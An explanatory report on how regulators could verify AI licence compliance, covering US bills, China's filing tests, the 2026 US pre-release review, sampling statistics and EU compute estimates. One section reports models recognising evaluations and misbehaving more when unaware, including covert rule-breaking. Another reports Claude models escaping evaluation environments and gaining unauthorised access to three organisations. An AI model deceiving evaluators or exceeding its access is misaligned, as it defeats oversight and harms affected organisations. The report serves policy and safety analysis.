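# Verifying compliance with licences for large AI training runs and deployments

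## What an AI licence would permit and what has to be verified

An artificial intelligence (AI) licence is permission from a public authority that a company must hold before it trains or deploys a specified AI model. The authority can refuse or withdraw the licence, and it attaches conditions that must continue to be met for the licence to remain valid. A condition might cap the computing power used in training, require a safety test before release, or require a filter to stay on while the public uses the model. Verification means checking whether the developer, the company that trains the model, meets those conditions. A verifier is any outside party that does this checking, whether a regulator, auditor, evaluator or foreign government.

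Verification is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. It owns or rents the machines, it writes the logs, and its staff know which jobs ran on which day. A bank also holds most of the evidence about itself, but an examiner can compare its books with those of the banks it trades with. Fewer outsiders see any part of a training run, perhaps a cloud provider, a chip vendor and an electricity company.

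### Training runs, deployment and compute thresholds

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by feeding data through the model, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. A training run is the whole process from the start to a usable set of weights, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, use tools or refuse certain requests, so a licence has to specify whether this later training counts as part of the same run.

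Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The developer can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, publish the weights so that anyone can run them, or use the model only inside the company, which is called internal deployment. A regulator can order a company to switch off a server, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so verification before release matters much more for models whose weights will be published.

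A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and it is often confused with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days, so 10,000 chips would finish it in 29 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips 290 days.

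A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI rules use 10^25 operations. Lawmakers like thresholds because a developer can estimate the compute before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large runs also need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders may be able to detect. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

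### Licences, reporting duties and tests

Several weaker arrangements can be mistaken for licences. One is the voluntary test, in which the developer chooses whether to take part. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that invites developers to submit frontier models, the most capable ones, for a 30-day review. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two members of Congress welcomed the order as an important step. A developer that declines such a review breaks no rule, so a verifier has no violation to find.

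A reporting duty requires the developer to inform the authority, but not to wait for a response. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The typical violation is a failure to report, which the authority can discover only through another source. Partly for this reason, Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act combine duties on developers with annual audits.

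A compulsory test comes closer to a licence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from the Republican Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes participation as mandatory for any developer above a compute threshold, which Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives as 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over the model for evaluation, but the requirement to participate does not itself require the model to pass.

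Under a licence, the developer must satisfy the authority before acting, so the authority can refuse an applicant who provides too little evidence. Under a reporting duty, the government would have to show that something was missing from the developer's file. The closest systems in operation are the American review of models before release and China's filing regime, though neither is a licence in the full sense.

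### The two American proposals

In December 2026 two proposals in the US Congress would create federal licences for AI, and neither is law.

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September; the House version is H.R. 10538. One part of the bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which its sponsors define by ability. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the term covers an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or one with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' one-page summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the earlier announcement, set a lower threshold. It also covered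 systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A verifier can count operations, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a system meets either definition, and the earlier one would also have required judging what a model might become.

The other part of the bill is the licensing system, which covers advanced AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a section-by-section summary of the bill counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations. Work on them would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department.

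Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that approval would be needed before deployment. The provision that matters most for verification is less well supported. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the secretary of the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Wilkins adds that the secretary could redefine "advanced" using a threshold that changes with the technology. This is consistent with Stan's figure if 10^25 is the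 starting value, but the exact statutory wording is needed to establish how far the secretary could move it.

The bill is in committee. In September, the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins described it as gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, though it was unclear whether moderates would back it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

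Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) described it on 28 November as a legislative framework, not an introduced bill, and Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, still called it a framework on 4 December. Every AI company would need a federal charter, with reapproval every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on the rest.

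Some of the framework's terms concern evidence of compliance. Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release, and government officials and certified nonprofits could test systems already in use. Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear who would have to apply.

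The main argument for licensing, made by Jayapal's office in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System* (Swenson, 2026), is that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines neither repair the damage nor truly deter the next offence. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all meet public terms before they do business. Sanders's office distrusts AI companies' promises to pause if their technology outran their safeguards. It says, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that none had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. For verification, the best argument for a licence is that it puts the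 work of proof on the party that has the records.

The most influential objection in Washington is that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth". Sanders replies that the two countries could reach an agreement, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. But each country's inspectors would need to trust evidence about the other's training runs, so his reply depends on reliable verification. The licensing authority is another concern. A pause that lasts until a department is fully staffed could continue for as long as Congress declines to fund the staff, and a secretary who can move the threshold can decide which companies stay in business. Large developers can also afford lawyers and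 compliance teams more easily than their smaller competitors can, so a licence may protect the large companies it was meant to restrain.

### Five claims inside "we complied"

A developer that tells a regulator "we complied with our licence" makes at least five separate claims:

1. The declared run used the compute the developer stated. A company with permission for 5 × 10^25 operations that quietly spends twice as much breaks this claim.
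2. The developer carried out the run as stated, with the declared data, methods and safety steps. The total can be correct and the content false, as when a run declared as a general assistant includes heavy training on computer intrusion.
3. There were no other runs. An undeclared run is one that the developer had to report and did not.
4. The model in use is the approved one, with its safeguards on. A company can submit a cautious version for testing and serve customers a different one, or switch off a costly filter once the testers have left.
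5. Internal use meets the conditions too. Staff may work with a model that is months ahead of the public one and has fewer restrictions.

The claims need to be separated because evidence for one often has no bearing on the others. Even a perfect record of a declared training run cannot rule out a second run in another building. A test in a government facility shows how the copy of the model in that facility behaves, but not which copy the developer's customers are using.

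Internal use is easy to overlook because no customers see it, but enforcing part of the Sanders and Casar bill would depend on checking it. Casar's statement on the bill lists AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans among the capabilities the bill would halt immediately. This work happens inside a company, before any release.

An executive can sign a quarterly certificate covering all five claims, but all the information it gives the verifier comes from the developer. Signing makes lying riskier and may lead a careful executive to ask questions inside the company. Testing systems in use would provide evidence about whether the public model is the approved one. The infrastructure access that Wilkins reports could help verify every claim if inspectors know which buildings to visit, but for undeclared runs the difficulty is finding those buildings. Continuous monitoring of hardware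 and cloud inputs could be another source of evidence, and Legisletter reports that S. 2938's plan for permanent federal oversight would have to include proposals for it.

### How many checks are enough

No verifier can examine everything a large developer does, so most schemes rest on samples. A check might be one stretch of a training run, one hour of server logs or one answer from the deployed model. Let f be the share of the activity that violates the licence, and let the verifier draw n pieces at random. Each check misses the violation with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one violating piece is

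1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the activity violates the licence, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and 299 have a 95% chance. In general, if a fraction p of the activity violates the licence, n checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding a violation.

| Share of activity that violates | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
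| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When violations take up a small fraction f of the activity, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes roughly 3/f checks. The total size of the activity hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, which makes it easier to monitor a run of several months. Violations that take up very little of the activity are hard to catch, because every tenfold cut in f multiplies the number of checks by ten.

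The formula holds only under two conditions, both of which a developer has reasons to undermine. First, each check must recognise a violation when it examines one. If a check does so only half the time, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 95% confidence takes 598 checks. Second, the developer must be unable to predict the sample. If a safeguard is off on 10% of days, one surprise visit on a random day has a 10% chance of finding it off, and four such visits a year have a 34% chance. Four announced visits may have no chance, however thorough the inspectors are. A thousand log entries from a single day when the safeguard was on do not help either, because they are not independent samples of the year.

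The most important condition for detecting a violation by sampling is that the pool the verifier samples from includes the violating activity. An undeclared run appears in no declared log, so if the verifier samples only declared logs, the fraction that show the run, f, is zero, and so is the chance of detection for any sample size n.

### When cheating does not pay

A licence does not need certain detection to work. A developer that weighs costs against benefits is better off complying when

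p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L the penalty and G the gain from the violation. If cheating is worth $100 million and the penalty is $1 billion, any p above 10% is enough. With 1% of activity in violation, 11 random checks reach that level, against the 299 needed for near-certainty. The condition also works in reverse, as a test of penalties. S. 2938, whose text Congress.wiki carries, sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day. With an even chance of detection, a fine at that minimum deters only a developer that gains less than $500,000 a day from the violation.

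Taking away the profit makes a fine a stronger deterrent. If the developer keeps G only when nobody catches it, the condition becomes p × L > (1 − p) × G. A fine equal to the gain then deters once p passes 50%, whereas without forfeiture p would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Tom's Guide reports that penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill include forfeiture of intellectual property and assets, loss of authorisation, and up to 20 years in prison for certain people who violate the law recklessly. Wilkins adds ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees. MeriTalk explains that the sponsors' "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

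Penalties of this size make a very small p sufficient in theory but probably not in practice, because p has to be the chance that a violation ends in a penalty, and detection is only the first step. Prosecutors who want a prison sentence for recklessness need evidence about what a person knew. A government may also hesitate to dissolve a company that hospitals or its own agencies depend on. If a violation has a 95% chance of being detected, a 50% chance of then being proved and a 50% chance of then being penalised, p is about 24%. The gain is also uncertain. A company that believes the first developer to reach some capability will dominate the market may put G so high that no fine it could pay would exceed it.

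### False alarms and attribution

Checks can also flag a developer that did nothing forbidden. By the same sampling formula, if each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, then 299 independent checks on a compliant developer have a 95% chance of producing at least one. More sampling therefore finds more violations but also produces more false alarms, unless the verifier also makes each check more exact.

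This problem is worse when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 licensed runs involve a violation, a method that flags 95% of violating runs and 5% of compliant ones will flag 19 violating runs and 49 compliant ones. Only 28% of the flagged runs are then real violations, even though the method classifies 95% of each kind of run correctly.

Mismatches can have innocent causes. When chips fail in the middle of a run, operators restart it from a saved copy and repeat some work, so the total no longer matches the plan. Clocks drift and logging software drops entries. Floating-point rounding depends on the order of additions, so two honest executions of the same calculation can differ in their last digits, and these differences can grow over a long run. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, but a wide tolerance makes cheating harder to detect, and a narrow one means honest developers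 spend their time answering queries.

A mismatch between the record and the world that survives all this still does not show who caused it or whether anyone intended it. The cause could be a manager's decision, an engineer's mistake, a cloud provider's fault, an intruder or the model itself. In incidents that MeriTalk lists, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from third-party evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Had a licence forbidden such access, the authority would have had proof that it happened, but would still have had to determine whether the developer, the firm that ran the environment, or both had broken the condition.

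Establishing the cause of a mismatch takes further steps, such as requesting the underlying records, repeating the check, interviewing staff and inspecting the site. The verifier needs rights of access for this, because it cannot follow up an alarm if it can only receive reports. A licence can also ease the problem by requiring the developer to keep logs good enough to explain a mismatch. Failure to produce them would then be a breach in itself, which the authority could prove without establishing what happened during the run. The penalty for that breach has to be large, or a developer with something to hide will accept the fine rather than reveal what happened.

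## Approval before release in China and the United States

China and the United States already have arrangements that can delay or block the release of an AI model. In China, anyone who provides an AI service to the public must file it with the internet regulator and meet published pass marks. The American arrangement is voluntary in law and its criteria are secret, but in June 2026 government intervention delayed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both countries rely mainly on evidence from tests done before the public gets access.

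### The Chinese filing, step by step

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, handles filings through its provincial offices. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so the filings provide no evidence about internal deployment.

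*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lets the provider do the first assessment itself or hire an outside agency. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets out how to do the assessment that Article 17 requires. The assessor marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches supporting material. If the provider assesses itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal assessment must all sign the report.

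The provider then submits the report with its filing. A service that falls short on some provisions gets the overall conclusion "partially met", and the provider has to explain why and how it plans to fix the shortfalls. Officials can decide how much non-conformity to accept, so the pass marks alone do not determine the outcome.

Officials also run their own tests. McMorrow and Hu (2024) reported in the Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* that staff from the CAC's local offices ask each model batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and review its training data and safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told them that a team had audited the company at its office. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months. The published standard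 evidently covers only part of what officials look for.

After approval, most of the evidence again comes from the provider. TC260-003 requires providers to monitor their services, deal with safety problems and handle complaints, and it recommends updating the test questions at least once a month. Providers must also organise another in-house assessment after "important" updates. If a provider classifies a change as unimportant, it does not have to organise a new assessment, and the regulator would need the provider's update records to dispute the classification.

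The successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps this arrangement. An assessor checks that a safety assessment record exists for each important update (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The 90% pass mark for a model's answers is in the main requirements, while the sample sizes are now in an appendix "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models.

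### What the Chinese samples can exclude

The two standards use the same list of 31 risks. Seventeen concern political content and discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights, and accuracy in sensitive services such as medicine. The standards also set the same sample sizes and pass marks for manual checks, although GB/T 45654-2025 applies the training-data sample size separately to text, images, audio and video.

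A pass allows a certain number of failures, so the formula for catching at least one violation is only the starting point. If the model fails on a share p of the questions in the bank, its chance of passing the 1,000-question test is the chance of 100 failures or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to 100) C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k).

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions fail. The table gives the failure rates that a result excludes with 95% confidence, first for a model that barely passes and then for one with no failures.

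| Manual check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed | Rates excluded by a bare pass | Rates excluded by no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 | above 4.6% | above 0.07% |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 | above 11.7% | above 0.3% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 | above 7.6% | above 1% |

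A model that fails on 9% of the question bank has an 88% chance of passing, one that fails on 11% has a 17% chance, and one that fails on 12% has a 3% chance. The test is quite good at separating models just below the 90% mark from those just above it, but it is not designed to find rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, and the model will pass even if it does. Increasing the sample to 100,000 questions would not change this, because the pass mark would then allow 10,000 failures.

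Averaging across risks also hides concentrated failures. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of the 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism. A model that failed all of these and nothing else would score about 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch it either, since a bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each risk. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20, and a model that failed only those 12 would have a refusal rate of 96%, one point above the pass mark. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

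These calculations assume that the questions are new to the model. However, the provider builds the bank, and one safety measure that GB/T 45654-2025 accepts is to optimise the model on a bank of risk questions and then retest it. If a provider trains and tests with the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions. The officials' own batch is better evidence because the provider has not seen it, although companies that share information can guess much of it.

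Content tests also don't measure some of the risks that American officials worry about. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological weapons, but its numerical tests are based on the 31 content risks, so a model could meet every pass mark and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### The American review and the releases of June 2026

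The American order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concentrates on cyber capabilities. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring these capabilities in AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for handling a model that worries the reviewers.

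The government intervened well before the 60 days were up. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A complete shutdown was the only form of compliance Anthropic could be sure of, and it was also easy for outsiders to verify, since anyone with an account could see that the models were gone.

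The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick may have had specific tests in mind, but another evaluator could not repeat them from his description.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before releasing it to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI used weaker wording in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that it was acting at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites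 national security concerns* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, but the eligibility criteria were unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions and that GPT-5.6 would become available the following day.

### Whether this was licensing

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard that made them comfortable with models at this level. He doubted that they would produce a good one soon, because senior officials were new to the subject and much of the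 federal testing centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order. Ball also thought delay was unusually expensive for AI companies, because they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the question.

The government says no licence exists. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The official said the order itself bars mandatory licensing.

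The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It does not prohibit officials from restricting a model under another law, and another section preserves every agency's legal authority. The government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, which are separate from the voluntary framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request that it could have refused, but it had just seen the government stop a competitor's model.

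The government has the better legal case, at least for GPT-5.6, because no published rule required OpenAI to wait. Ball's account of how the arrangement worked in practice is closer to the truth, because officials asked for a restriction, approved customers and later agreed to a wider release. But his prediction of an indefinite "no" was wrong, since both releases went ahead before the framework was finished. Officials gave approval without a published standard, so outsiders cannot tell what changed between the restriction and its removal. OpenAI agreed to the delay but, as DW reports, did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

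### Where the framework stands in December 2026

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework document was not classified, but the White House had not published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

After officials met technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. This exemption complicates verification, since nobody can recall published weights. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely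 missed the preview. CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no later report records its release.

The framework is also still voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make reviews mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline,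 the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would lead to unreviewed releases.

That shortage is plausible, since the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the president could help the centre, perhaps by bringing it more money. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry, and outsiders could not detect this without published reports.

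A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies is moving faster. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but that would reveal little about what the auditors will be allowed to see.

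### Why an outsider cannot verify a secret condition

To verify compliance, an evaluator compares what a developer did with what the condition required. If the requirement is unknown, the share of activity that violates it is undefined, so sampling cannot estimate it. Suppose an independent laboratory tests GPT-5.6 thoroughly and finds that it breaks into a certain kind of server in 20% of attempts. The laboratory can report that rate, but it cannot say whether the model should have been a covered frontier model, or whether the government treated OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic.

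The developer also cannot prove to its customers or a court that it met a standard it is not free to disclose, although it can prove that it attended meetings and handed over the model. An auditor with a security clearance could read the thresholds and confirm compliance, but the public would have to trust the auditor. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, so few auditors could do this at present.

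There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that has the exact test questions can train its model to answer them, and a detailed cyber benchmark might help attackers. These reasons apply much less to the pass rule. The government could keep the test items classified but publish which abilities it measures, how it scores them, what score triggers a restriction and what a developer must do to have one lifted. China publishes its pass marks but lets the provider write most of the questions. Combining public pass marks with questions known only to the evaluator would be easier to verify than either system.

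Some of the June restrictions were specific enough to check. If GPT-5.6 was available only to approved companies, the government could compare OpenAI's customer records with its own list of those companies. Only someone with both the records and the list could make this comparison, and they would still be relying on records supplied by OpenAI.

### Models that recognise a test

A test before release shows how a model will behave later only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as a fictional company with very few files or an opportunity to misbehave that is too convenient. A model may respond to these clues by behaving better in tests than in use, even if the developer didn't intend it to. This would undermine a government review as much as the developer's own.

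Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate the probability that each was a test. The score was the chance that a model gives a random test a higher probability than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether it changes their behaviour.

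*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, provides better evidence on behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that being aware of a test made the model take fewer covert actions, while being unaware made it take more. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the experiment doesn't show exactly how much.

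According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit contained an unprompted remark by the model that it might be in a test. The model probably recognised tests more often than this, because a model can react to the signs of a test without mentioning them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

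By February 2026, the problem had affected an outside evaluation. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model so often said they were being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. More capable models have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not hold for those that governments review now.

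The sampling formula shows how much recognition could matter. Let f be the share of cases in which a model misbehaves in real use, and r the share of tests that it recognises and therefore passes. If it behaves normally in the remaining tests, the failure rate an evaluator sees is

f × (1 − r).

If f is 1% and the model recognises 13% of tests, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence rises only from 299 to 343. If it recognises 90%, the number rises tenfold, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The share recognised, r, is likely to be highest in tests of serious misconduct, because these are the hardest to make realistic, so an average over all tests can understate r for those tests.

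The American review could also err in the opposite direction, because a model that held back on a test of cyber capability could fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by briefly training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, but this requires deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

To make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, evaluators build tests from real user requests and real software projects. They also search the model's reasoning for remarks about testing, report results with and without those cases, and use suppression experiments like Anthropic's to estimate what the model would do if it didn't recognise the test. Reading the whole record of a task also helps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked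 the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

All these methods have limits. A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, and suppressing one internal pattern may change other behaviour too. The most direct method is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a random sample of real use, which removes the need to imitate real use. Neither the Chinese pass marks nor the 30-day American preview allows this comparison, because both apply before the model has public users.

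## Measuring a declared training run against the EU's compute threshold

The Chinese and American reviews test existing models, but the European Union's AI Act starts earlier, with the compute a developer expects to use. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind that only the most advanced models could cause. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

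The EU supervises large training runs but does not require a licence for them. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but it can continue training and release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can intervene later and even have a model withdrawn from the market.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they allocate chips in advance. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's development. A notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer estimated it.

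In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined how a regulator could check such a figure. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position, and its advice differs from the guidelines in several places.

### Two ways to count the operations

One method starts from the hardware:

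C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and L the duration in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish, so U is typically between 20% and 60% in language model training. H depends on the number format, because a chip typically runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

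The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the model forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate the adjustments to the weights takes about four. Some models use only part of their network for each token. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion per token, P is 50 billion, so the size of the published file is not enough to work out P.

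Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, all active, and its training data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. A more detailed calculation that includes this work gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more.

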